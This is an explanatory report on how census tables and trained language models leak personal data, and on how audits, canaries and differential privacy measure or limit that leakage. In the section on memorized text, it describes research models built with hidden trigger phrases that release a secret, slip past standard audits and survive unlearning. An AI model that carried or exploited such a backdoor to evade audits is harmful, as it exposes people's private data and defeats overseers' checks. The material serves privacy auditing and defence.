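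The US Census Bureau used computers to test whether the published tables from its 2010 census revealed individual records. It had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million residents, nearly 500 per person, many of them for single blocks. It had protected residents' records mainly by swapping those of some households between areas. Using a subset of the tables, its researchers reconstructed a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for every resident. About 46 percent of these matched a confidential record exactly, and 71 percent did if the age could be off by one year. By linking the reconstructed records to commercial databases that contained names, the researchers correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population. For the 2020 census, the bureau adopted differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record, and added random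 noise to nearly all figures below state level.

Many users of census data objected. In a 2022 paper, the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. In their simulation, random guesses about who lived on each block would have produced most of the matches the bureau reported. Maricato's mismatched prompts serve as a control in extraction tests.

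John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, and colleagues responded in 2023 with a more detailed analysis. They reported that in 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people, an outsider could confirm from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct. Within those blocks, they inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the largest group on their block, with 95 percent accuracy. Guessing the most common answer would be wrong for all of these people, so chance cannot explain the result. The result does not settle whether less accurate local statistics were justified, because people differ on how much harm it does to reveal someone's race or age.

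### What a table has and a model lacks

A minimum count works reasonably well for tables because it counts the people the rule protects. The office knows how many records went into each cell, and each extra contributor makes it harder to isolate one of them. An extraction threshold counts tokens, which doesn't measure how many people's records a model drew on. FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) describes research that found models trained on larger datasets are less vulnerable to attacks that identify their training data. But effectively removing the vulnerability would take impractically large datasets, so no equivalent of a ten-contributor minimum is available.

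An office also builds each table from a few variables, such as age, sex and area, and a checker can read every cell. A language model has billions of weights, and people can ask it about any subject in any wording. The EDPB guidelines treat AI models as a kind of aggregate data, from which someone can extract information about a person by prompting. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) places a trained model anywhere between a statistical summary and a copy of the original records, depending on how much detail it retains.

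The ways a table can leak are also well understood. Someone can subtract one total from another or recognise a rare person, and a checker can look for both risks, though neither can always be prevented. The two-company example gives a logical reason for the minimum of three. Nobody has a comparable argument that a model cannot leak a secret if it repeats at most 50 tokens in a row. Short secrets such as diagnoses fit under that limit, and an attacker can change methods after the test.

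Some models are more like a table. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a hospital that releases a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with a handful of coefficients fitted to data from several thousand patients. *Quantitative Data* lists model coefficients among the statistics that staff can release without further checks. That reasoning relies on having many patients and few coefficients, so it does not extend to a language model with billions of weights.

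### Trained models at the airlock

Researchers who train a model on confidential records inside a secure environment usually want to use it outside. The model must first pass through the airlock, the review of everything that leaves the environment. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 14 such facilities in the UK and six elsewhere. None had a mature process for checking models. They relied on manual checks, which Jefferson and colleagues thought were probably inadequate because staff cannot read a file of weights as they would read a table and could miss confidential data in it.

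Refusing to release any models would avoid the disclosure risk, but it would hinder science. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) notes that other scientists cannot reproduce results from a model that cannot be released.

The British project GRAIMatter proposed a way to review trained machine learning models. *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022) makes recommendations for facilities that hold confidential data. The version in DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* covers three stages: before a project starts, while it runs inside the facility, and when the researcher asks to release the model. In the main checks, as Brännvall and colleagues describe them, facility staff withhold some data from the research team and use it to attack the finished model.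 In one attack, they try to tell which people's records were in the training data, and in another they try to infer a missing detail about a person. The recommendations call for attacks because nobody can reliably predict a model's vulnerability in advance. They also warn against relying on averages alone.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free software package that supports part of this review. Before training, it checks the model type and settings and warns the researcher about choices likely to reveal individual records. For some models, it can also switch to a differentially private training method. After training, it runs attacks on the finished model. It also detects when a researcher has changed the settings without retraining, which would make the reported settings misleading. Brännvall and colleagues suggest using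 the checks before training to clear low-risk models and saving the heavier tests for the rest.

Findata, the Finnish authority that grants access to health and social data for research, relies more on documentation. According to Brännvall and colleagues, applicants use its form, dated April 2025, to report how they built a model, how they plan to use it and, among many other things, whether they have tested it with attacks. The form takes little effort to complete, but even honest answers about training settings do not measure how much a model leaks.

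These checks still require a judgement that few of a facility's staff can make. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, a paper that Ritchie co-wrote, says that checking models is very much a specialist activity. Brännvall and colleagues, summarising the paper, add that experts have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk. A checker who gets a vulnerability score from an attack therefore has no agreed threshold, like the minimum of ten, to compare it with.

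### What an extraction test could borrow

An auditor could use a length limit as principles-based checkers use a minimum count, only to decide which cases need an explanation. If a model output more than 50 tokens of training text, the developer would have to explain why the match is harmless, perhaps by showing that the text is a software licence. A researcher might similarly justify publishing a count of two cancer cases. If the model stayed under the limit, the auditor would still test for leaked diagnoses, phone numbers and near-copies, and could refuse to pass it.

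The auditor would also need the independence and authority of an output checker. Brännvall and colleagues recommend that whoever tests a model work independently of whoever decides to release it. A facility's staff can read every table a researcher wants to publish, but nobody can read every answer a chatbot gives to millions of users. People can realistically review the decision to release a model, along with the matches and test results that support it.

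Differencing also gives auditors a reason to keep a record of everything released from the same data. Suppose a company trains a model on customer messages, then retrains it without one customer's messages after she asks for their deletion. Someone who kept the first model can compare it with the second and look for text to which the first assigns a much higher probability. An auditor would make the same comparison to detect a leaked door code, but here it would point to the customer who asked for the deletion. Both models might still pass a 50-token test when tested separately.

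The two-company problem has a close parallel in federated learning, where each organisation trains on its own records and sends an update to a server, which combines the updates into one shared model. Brännvall and colleagues point out that if only two organisations take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. Sweden's data protection authority examined such a project between two healthcare providers and could not rule out that each might gain access to the other's personal data.

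A useful record would list every version of a model, every customised copy, and the total number of queries users have sent. A query limit per account is not enough. Brännvall and colleagues cite one AI provider's report that people used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A company that hosts its own model can count queries across accounts and withdraw a version that turns out to leak. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer keep such a record.

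## How much does a test that finds nothing show?

A test may recover no training text because the model leaks little, or because the test is too weak to find what leaks. Brännvall and colleagues therefore argue that privacy tests should meet the standards other fields set for measurements. For example, a laboratory that finds no drug residue in a meat sample has to know how much its method could have missed. EU rules accept a screening method for such residues only if it wrongly clears at most 5 percent of the samples that exceed the limit. Laboratories can also check their methods on shared reference samples, but Brännvall and colleagues know of no equivalent for testing whether a model exposes information about people.

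Evidence about leakage can be sorted into three types. Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, that leakage stays below a stated limit under any attack. Empirical evidence comes from running attacks. A successful attack shows that the model leaks, unless chance or a flaw in the test explains it. Indirect evidence consists of facts about how a developer built the model, such as its size and the amount of training data. It is easy to gather and can support a judgement, but it does not measure leakage or set a limit on it. An extraction threshold relies on empirical evidence, so its value depends on what the attack could have found.

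### No hits in 10,000 passages

Brännvall and colleagues want every such test to come with a detection limit, a bias and an uncertainty. The detection limit is the smallest amount of leakage the test would reliably find. Bias is a systematic difference between the test's result and what the same attack would achieve on the released model. It can arise if the tested records are more typical than those of the people most at risk. Uncertainty is the range in which the true figure probably lies.

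Uncertainty matters even when the result is zero. Suppose an auditor draws n = 10,000 passages at random from a model's training data, runs the 50-token test on each and recovers none. If the test would succeed on a share q of all the training passages, the chance of seeing no success in the sample is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For a large sample, that value is close to

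q = 3 ÷ n

Here, the clean result is compatible with up to 0.03 percent of the training passages being ones that the same test would extract. If the training data contain a billion passages, that is up to about 300,000.

The upper bound falls only in proportion to the number of passages tested. To lower it to 1,000 passages in a billion, the auditor would need a clean sample of three million. If a rule permits a failure rate of 0.01 percent, the auditor should compare that rate with the upper bound instead of the observed zero. Passing then takes a clean sample of about 30,000. This protects against an unlucky sample but fails some models that meet the rule. No sample is large enough to show that a model meets a permitted rate of zero.

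The sample gives almost no evidence about whether any one person's data leaks. If exactly one medical letter among the billion passages leaks, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. The bound also covers only what this test would extract. It leaves out text that would emerge only with a longer prompt or more samples, or would count only if near-verbatim matches were accepted.

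### A test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand

The 50-token test rarely mistakes ordinary text for memorized text. Membership inference, in which an attacker guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, produces more false alarms. A correct guess can do harm by itself. For example, if all the training records come from an addiction clinic, it reveals that someone was a patient there.

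Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a membership test that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the records that a model never saw. An auditor who runs it on 1,000 training records should expect one flag even if the model leaks nothing. Chance produces three or more flags in 8 percent of such audits and four or more in 1.9 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.

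Suppose that the model exposes one person so badly that the test always flags their record. The auditor still needs three false alarms to reach four flags, so the model passes 92 percent of the time. With two such people it passes 74 percent of the time, and with three, 37 percent. The model is certain to fail only when the test flags at least four exposed people. If a weaker attack finds each exposed record with a probability of one half, 12 people must be exposed before the auditor has a 95 percent chance of noticing. If the probability is one in ten, 67 people must be exposed.

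A larger test can detect leakage when a smaller share of records is exposed, but that share can represent more people. The table assumes the same rate of false alarms and an attack that finds every exposed record. It also accounts for chance variation in the number of exposed records in the sample, so the limit for 1,000 records is about seven instead of four.

| Training records tested | Flags needed | Smallest share reliably detected | Number of records |
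|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67% | About 7 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13% | About 13 |
| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036% | About 36 |

In practice the auditor also has to estimate the rate of false alarms. If the only evidence for that rate is one flag among 1,000 records the model never saw, the auditor needs seven flags among the training records instead of four.

### The records that an average hides

Early studies of membership inference often reported the attacker's average accuracy. Suppose an attacker looks at 10,000 training records and 10,000 others, recognizes 100 of the training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. The attacker will be right 50.25 percent of the time on average, which looks like guessing, even though 100 people have lost their privacy.

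Researchers now usually report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. They make the test strict enough to flag only, say, 0.1 percent of records outside the training data, then measure the share of training records it flags. In the example, that share is about 1 percent, and nearly all the flags are correct.

Even this measure can hide the worst cases, as Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). They used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the same 50,000 pictures, to calculate a separate rate for each picture. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the test identified 4 percent of the training pictures overall, but it identified the most exposed picture 99.9 percent of the time.

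They also describe an extreme case called "name and shame", a system that announces whether one particular person's record was in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. An average over a million records would make this system look almost perfectly private. An average extraction rate can hide a serious leak about one person in the same way.

Aerni and colleagues then re-tested five methods of protecting training data that come without a formal guarantee. They adapted the attack to methods that the standard one suited badly, and measured its success on records designed to resemble the most exposed ones. The attack's true positive rate was between two and more than 50 times higher than on ordinary records. The method that had looked most private came second to last for privacy. It trains the released model only on artificial images, and its advocates had argued that it was private partly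 because those images did not look like the originals.

All five methods protected classifiers of small images, so the error may be larger or smaller for language models. But weak tests have understated leakage in language models too. A standard membership test adds up a model's errors over a text and ignores correlations between errors on neighbouring tokens. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) adjusted the test for these correlations and in one case identified up to 87.5 times as many training records, with a trivial increase in computation.

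The result of a membership test also depends on the comparison data. Strong tests compare the model with reference models, which the tester trains on similar data. Brännvall and colleagues cite a test of a fine-tuned language model that, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, identified 18.9 percent of training records when the reference model's data came from the same source and 4.9 percent when the data were similar but came from elsewhere. A developer who holds the original data can avoid this problem by setting some of it aside at random before training.

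### What happens when the exposed records go

A developer who has found the most exposed records might delete them and retrain. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tried this with the same kind of image classifier. They ranked all 50,000 training pictures by how easily a membership test identified them, removed the top 5,000 and trained new models on the rest.

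Before the removal, the test identified 1.5 percent of training pictures at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. Among the 45,000 pictures that were to stay, it identified only 0.1 percent, so the expected improvement was roughly fifteenfold. After retraining, the rate on those 45,000 was 0.6 percent, because pictures that had been safe were now much easier to identify.

The likely explanation is that exposure depends on how unusual a record is compared with the others. Removing the oddest pictures makes the next oddest stand out more. Removing 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 hardest to identify, had no such effect, so the smaller dataset does not explain the result.

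An audit therefore applies to one model and one set of training data. If a hospital removes some patients' records and retrains the model, the earlier audit no longer shows how exposed the remaining patients are. Removing every passage that fails a 50-token test might also change how exposed the remaining passages are, but these experiments measured membership in image data and did not test that.

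### Checking a test with canaries

Nobody knows in advance which real records a model leaks, so a tester cannot tell how many a test has missed. Canaries help because the tester knows which ones were in the training data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for language models.

They had Google's Gemma 3 12B write 6,000 artificial texts at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, so the texts were unusual but mostly still resembled language. They then split the texts at random into two sets of 3,000. They added one set to a collection of real company emails, repeating each text ten times, and kept the other out as a control. After fine-tuning the same model on this collection, they audited it by running two attacks on both sets.

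- In the extraction attack, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checked whether its next ten were right, allowing up to five edits. They subtracted the number of successes on the control set, which the model could only have guessed.
- In the membership attack, they compared the probability the model gave each canary before and after fine-tuning. A large rise suggests that the canary was in the training data. They reported the strength of this attack with a 95 percent confidence interval.

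The canaries made up 6.4 percent of the training data, a high share chosen to get clear results. A developer auditing a model for release might use fewer. The ten-token answers are also too short to count under a 50-token threshold.

Canaries can also help estimate what share of leaks the threshold test misses. Suppose a stronger attack shows that a model leaks 200 of its canaries, and the 50-token test recovers 40 of them, or one in five. If the test then finds nothing in 10,000 real passages, correcting for the leaks it misses raises the upper bound on the share of passages that leak from 0.03 to 0.15 percent, or 1.5 million in a billion. This correction assumes that real records leak in the same way as the canaries, which nobody can check directly.

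The result depends heavily on the choice of canary. Developers had often inserted strings of random tokens and concluded that their models memorized little. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that models memorize other texts more easily, and that researchers who extract real data find the texts that come out most easily. Panda, Tang and colleagues made canaries by adding one rare or new token to an ordinary passage. On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, a simple membership test identified 49.6 percent of these canaries and 4.2 percent of the random ones.

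Mitchell and colleagues prefer canaries that look like plausible user data, because a token that appears nowhere else is an easy target and real personal records do not contain one. Their canaries also produced stronger results than random tokens, except when each canary appeared 30 times. An auditor concerned with the worst case has reason to use random tokens as well.

The number of training runs required also limits these audits. A standard audit inserts one canary into some of well over 100 training runs and checks whether the attack can identify which runs included it (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, *Detectability without Interference*, 2026). Newer audits put many canaries into a single run, and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a statistical method for getting stronger evidence from that run. But canaries can interfere with one another. Aerni and colleagues give the example of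 a picture of a boat on land, which is odd enough for a model to memorize. If an auditor inserts many such pictures, the model learns that boats can be on land, and each picture becomes harder to detect.

Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, avoid canaries and attacks altogether. During training, each record has a gradient g, which describes how the weights would have to change to reduce the model's error on that record. At each step, they calculate

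gᵀS⁻¹g

where S is a matrix that summarizes the gradients of the other records, with a small constant added. The score is high when few other records push the weights in the same direction. Its total over the whole of training sets an upper limit on how much the weights can reveal about whether the record was included. Every record gets a score, and the score was a strong predictor of which texts the researchers could extract. To save computation, though, they compare each record only with others in the same training batch. The score is better for ranking records by risk than for stating the chance that a given attack will succeed.

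### Leaks that audits passed

An auditor might use a membership test in place of an extraction test because it can detect leaks that never produce a long match, but the two tests can disagree. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tests whether the records most open to membership inference are also easy to extract. Even for the training record that was easiest to extract, an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

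*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, August 2026) reports the opposite and more worrying failure, in which audits miss a real leak. The researchers built language models from which a single prompt recovered a secret word for word, then ran the audits that practitioners use. Loss-based audits, which measure how well a model predicts a text from its own preceding words, came close to chance when the secret was short. The standard prefix-suffix test found nothing. A test that uses reference models and takes more computation detected the leak in the fine-tuned models but missed the one in another release they had built. No single audit they tried caught every leak they planted, and they also prove that neither kind of measurement limits the other.

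They created these leaks deliberately, which requires control over how the model is trained or served. The results do not show that ordinary training produces such leaks. But a developer that wants to pass an audit has that control, and so does a company that fine-tunes models for others.

Che and colleagues also found that a successful extraction can mislead, because the opening words of some canaries make the rest easy to guess. In one experiment, guessing from the opening words, without the model trained on the canaries, reproduced 32.1 percent of the more predictable canaries and none of the 39 that were harder to guess. An auditor who inserts predictable canaries could therefore report a leak where there is none, or overestimate how sensitive the test is and trust a later result of zero too much.

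## What can differential privacy guarantee that a length limit cannot?

An extraction test tries particular attacks on a finished model, so a better attack can overturn its result. With differential privacy, the developer adds random noise during training, which provably limits how much any one record can change the resulting model. This limit holds whatever attack someone tries later.

### The definition

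Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes δ as the probability that the guarantee fails. Developers set δ close to zero, and the guarantee is called pure when δ is exactly zero. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far the probabilities of an outcome with and without the record may differ. At ε = 2, an outcome can be at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely with the record as without it.

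The set S can describe any outcome, including "the attacker learns Marta Lindqvist's door code", however many tokens match and whether the model outputs the code in digits, words or Spanish. If an attacker would guess the code with a probability of 1 in 10,000 from a model trained without her message, pure differential privacy at ε = 2 keeps that probability below 7.4 in 10,000 for a model trained with it. The guarantee holds for any number of prompts because it covers the weights and therefore anything that someone later does with them. That includes fine-tuning on other data, which brought back whole passages of novels in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

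A counterfactual comparison measures the difference between models trained with and without a record, and differential privacy bounds that difference in advance. Che and colleagues prove that under pure differential privacy, replacing one record with another changes the average value of any score between 0 and 1 by at most tanh(ε/2). That cap is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 2. Above ε = 4 it exceeds 0.96, so it rules out almost nothing.

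### Training with noise

The usual method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program picks a random batch of records.
2. For each record, it computes the gradient, the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that record. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shortens it to C. This is called clipping, and it caps the influence of an unusual record.
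3. The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C, divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
4. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, adds the step's privacy loss to a running total. The developer chooses the noise and the number of steps so that the total stays within ε.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives σ as 0.614, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences and 100,000 steps. At this σ, a single sequence can move the weights more than the typical noise does in a step it takes part in. The rest of its protection comes from the random choice of batches. The training data had 13 trillion tokens, so each sequence of 1,024 tokens had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch and took part in about four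 steps, and an attacker cannot tell which ones.

The noise is the same size for a batch of 500 as for one of 500,000, so it has less effect on a larger batch. In the blog post announcing *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

### What counts as one record

The developer chooses the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record. It can be a passage, a document or everything one person wrote. VaultGemma's guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 in ten billion, and its unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It also drew some documents more than once, up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

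If the same secret appears in k records, the general rule multiplies ε by k. Seven copies at ε = 2 give ε = 14, which lets an outcome become about 1.2 million times as likely. Che and colleagues show that this rule is looser than necessary for memorization scores. For two copies at ε = 1, the exact cap on the difference in score is 0.632, while the rule gives 0.762. But the exact cap still approaches 1 as the number of copies grows.

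A person's data may be spread over many records. The medical notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used came to about 14 per patient. If a developer had trained on them with ε = 2 per note, the guarantee for the average patient's notes together would have been ε = 28, which corresponds to a factor of more than a trillion. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user as a unit is better when developers can tell whose data is whose. They also explain that, under VaultGemma's guarantee, if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that wasn't trained on it, but the model can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

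Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, argue that a whole record is often the wrong thing to protect. Most of an email is harmless, and the sensitive part may be one number that other emails repeat. They define confidentiality by comparing training on the text with training on the same text with the secret blanked out. Their method removes duplicate sentences, blanks out the secrets that an automatic tool finds, and uses DP-SGD only on sentences that might still contain a secret.

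If the tool misses a share γ of secrets, a secret drawn at random has an effective ε of

ln(1 + γ × (e^ε − 1))

If a tool for removing secrets misses one in ten, training with ε = 2 gives an effective ε of about 0.49. But that figure averages over all secrets, most of which the tool removed. Any secret it missed still has ε = 2.

### Counting guesses instead of tokens

Che and colleagues also work out which secrets differential privacy keeps from an attacker. Their attacker can send any number of prompts and see the probability of every next token, but must then submit a list of m guesses. The guarantee depends on the secret's min-entropy, H = −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of the secret's most likely value. A random ten-digit number has about 33 bits of min-entropy, and a fair coin flip has one.

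Without the record, m guesses succeed with a probability of at most m × 2^−H. Pure differential privacy multiplies this by at most e^ε. To keep the attacker's chance of success at or below a level τ, it is therefore enough that

H ≥ ε × log₂ e + log₂(m ÷ τ)

This form holds for τ up to one half. For ε = 2, m = 1,000 guesses and τ = 1 percent, the first term is 2.9 bits and the second is 16.6, so the secret needs about 19.5 bits. Ten random digits have well over that, and the attacker's chance is below one in a million.

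A random four-digit code has 13.3 bits. An attacker with 1,000 guesses would find it 10 percent of the time without the model, and the guarantee at ε = 2 caps the chance with the model at 74 percent. If the code opens a door that locks after one wrong try, the cap is 0.074 percent, so the code is still safe. A yes-or-no diagnosis has at most one bit. If both answers are equally likely, an attacker is right half the time without the model. A companion formula, 1 − e^−ε × (1 − κ), where κ is the chance of success without the record, caps the chance with the model at 93 percent.

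The table shows how these limits change with ε. The second column gives the min-entropy needed to keep 1,000 guesses to a 1 percent chance of success.

| ε | Bits needed | Ten random digits (33.2 bits) | Highest chance of guessing an evenly balanced yes-or-no secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1 | Protected | 82% |
| 2 | 19.5 | Protected | 93% |
| 5 | 23.8 | Protected | 99.7% |
| 8 | 28.2 | Protected | 99.98% |
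| 16 | 39.7 | Not assured | Nearly 100% |

Each extra copy of the secret raises the requirement by ε × log₂ e bits, which is 2.9 bits at ε = 2. Ten random digits contain 33.2 bits, so they are still protected with five copies, which require 31.0 bits, but not with six, which require 33.9.

The attacker's prior knowledge also matters. Someone who knows the first six digits of a phone number has only four left to guess, or 13 bits. Average predictability is a poor guide to min-entropy, which depends on the most likely value. In one experiment by Che and colleagues, 140 of 240 planted secrets met the safety threshold when judged by the model's average surprisal, but a direct search for the most likely value showed that those 140 fell below it.

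Che and colleagues also released noisy counts of a planted secret at ε = 1 and gave an attacker four guesses. The attacker recovered a 2.5-bit secret 41 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent from guessing the four most likely values without the release. It recovered a random ten-bit secret 1 percent of the time.

The min-entropy rule therefore handles the cases that a length limit gets wrong. It protects a short random account number. It also protects a private letter of 50 tokens, which easily meets the min-entropy requirement even if each token adds only one bit. The rule still allows a privately trained model to output a multiplication table, because the table has almost no min-entropy after its first lines.

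### Memorized text that will not come out

Differential privacy limits both the memorization and the extraction of a record. Che and colleagues' proof that neither memorization nor extraction limits the other depends on two artificial constructions.

In one case, the model gives each true token of a secret the same probability as several decoys. With four options at each of four steps, 256 continuations are equally likely. Memorization scores are high because the model gives the true tokens much higher probabilities than a model trained without the secret would, but an attacker has no way to choose among the 256 candidates. Che and colleagues trained Pythia 410M on such data. A test based on the model's error told the secrets apart from other text perfectly, but greedy decoding failed to recover them. A list of 16 candidates contained the secret in 1 of 16 trials, the rate expected from picking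 16 of the 256 at random.

In the other construction, the model behaves as before when prompted with any opening of the record itself, and it outputs the secret only after a special trigger phrase. Such a leak escapes ordinary audits and can also survive attempts to delete data. Che and colleagues planted one secret behind a trigger and another in plain text, then tested two methods for making a model forget, running each until a checking program reported both secrets gone. In Pythia 1.4B, recovery of the plain secret from its own opening words fell from 92 percent to 4 percent or less. The trigger still recovered the secret planted behind it 81 percent of the time after one method and every time after the other.

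### Models trained privately from the start

VaultGemma was the largest openly released model trained entirely with differential privacy when it came out in September 2025. *VaultGemma* compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. The scores below come from tests of school science (ARC-E), choosing a sensible next sentence (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

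| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers estimate that training with differential privacy left VaultGemma roughly five years behind models trained without it. Some of the gap has other causes, since VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. The gap was largest in general knowledge, where VaultGemma scored less than a third as high as Gemma 3.

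Google repeated the Gemma 3 report's memorization test on about a million of VaultGemma's training passages. It found no exact matches and none within a 10 percent edit distance, although the same test found memorization in every non-private Gemma model. By the arithmetic in the previous section, finding no matches is still compatible with about three passages in a million that the test could extract. A uniform sample also consists largely of text that appears only once or a few times, and the privacy guarantee is strongest for that text and weakest for text with many copies.

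The guarantee directly causes some of the loss of knowledge. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model, on Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. They asked it to write articles on those topics and used a second model to check each claim against the original. On AI topics, 32.9 percent of claims were correct before any fine-tuning, 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6 percent after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. Private training had therefore taught the model nothing measurable about these topics.

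At ε = 16 the score was 33.8 percent, and the difference from ordinary training was not clearly significant. Human raters, though, found fewer supported claims after private training. Among the better articles, the source supported a 0.32 share of claims, compared with 0.54 after ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors to the noise, which flattens the model's probabilities and makes wrong tokens more likely. A privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the data. Differential privacy treats a rare public fact in the same way as a secret, so the limit that makes a patient's name hard to extract also makes it hard for a hospital's model to remember a rare side effect.

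Google researchers have since turned to fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a conference talk by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026), covers how to adapt models to private data, manage the extra computation and audit the results.

### Clipping, noise and other remedies in fine-tuning

DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, and clipping alone reduces accuracy only slightly. Noor and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, clipping alone and full DP-SGD at ε = 5 on the four models in which they had planted email addresses and phone numbers.

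Clipping delayed extraction in some models. At ten repetitions, an attacker recovered 64.4 percent of the identifiers from Llama 3.2 1B after ordinary training and almost none after clipping. At 50 repetitions, clipping no longer helped, and the attacker recovered all of them. In Gemma 3 1B, clipping increased recovery at 50 repetitions from 61.7 percent to 83.3 percent.

With noise added, the attacker recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts across all the models and repetition levels, and drawing ten random samples per identifier also recovered nothing. But the noise reduced accuracy substantially. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.7 percent with clipping alone to 47.4 percent with noise added. VaultGemma's fell from 63.9 to 32.4 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Gemma 2 2B lost much less,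 falling from 86.3 to 73.8 percent.

Che and colleagues also found no measurable memorization when they fine-tuned Pythia 410M with differential privacy at values of ε from 0.05 to 16, with up to eight copies of each planted text. Without differential privacy, the memorization score rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight. In most of the private runs, the theoretical cap on the score was close to 1, so those runs could not have revealed a violation of the guarantee. In the eight runs where the cap was low enough to test, the scores stayed under it.

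Szep and colleagues compared DP-SGD with three other remedies on medical and financial text. Unlearning trains a finished model to forget listed names. Regularization discourages the model from learning those names during fine-tuning. Preference training rewards answers that leave names out.

On the German discharge letters, differential privacy did best when the name of any patient in the data counted as a hit, reducing such hits by more than 60 percent. But its results varied between runs, and models trained with it sometimes produced repetitive text. Unlearning and preference training were more stable and did better when the attacker drew 32 samples per prompt. Combining preference training with differential privacy did not preserve that advantage.

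These alternatives need a list of names, and developers can measure their success only by attacking the result. DP-SGD needs no list, so it also covers sensitive details that nobody noticed in the data.

### A bound made for copyright

Copyright infringement concerns the wording that a model outputs, and a few leaked bits about a novel rarely matter. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore proposed a looser condition called near access-freeness. It compares a model p with a safe model that never had access to a copyrighted work C. For any prompt x, the condition in its strongest form requires

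p(V | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(V | x)

where V is the set of outputs substantially similar to C. Suppose the safe model would produce a particular passage by accident with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. With k = 20, the real model may produce it with a probability of at most 1 in 2⁸⁰, which is still negligible. If a user pastes the passage into the prompt and asks for a copy, both models will comply, and the condition allows this.

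A developer can meet the condition without adding noise. The basic method splits the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined system gives every output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. A passage that only one model has memorized then becomes unlikely. The condition doesn't restrict the weights, which could encode every book in the training data. It can therefore suit a hosted service, but it gives no protection once someone has the two underlying models.

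Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user copy its training data word for word. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so a user can extract k bits with one prompt and k more with the next. At k = 20, five well-chosen prompts could extract all 100 bits of the passage above. In another construction, a single prompt that describes a work's unprotected ideas makes the model output the work's full text. Cohen also recounts the legal criticism that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that the same text was available elsewhere.

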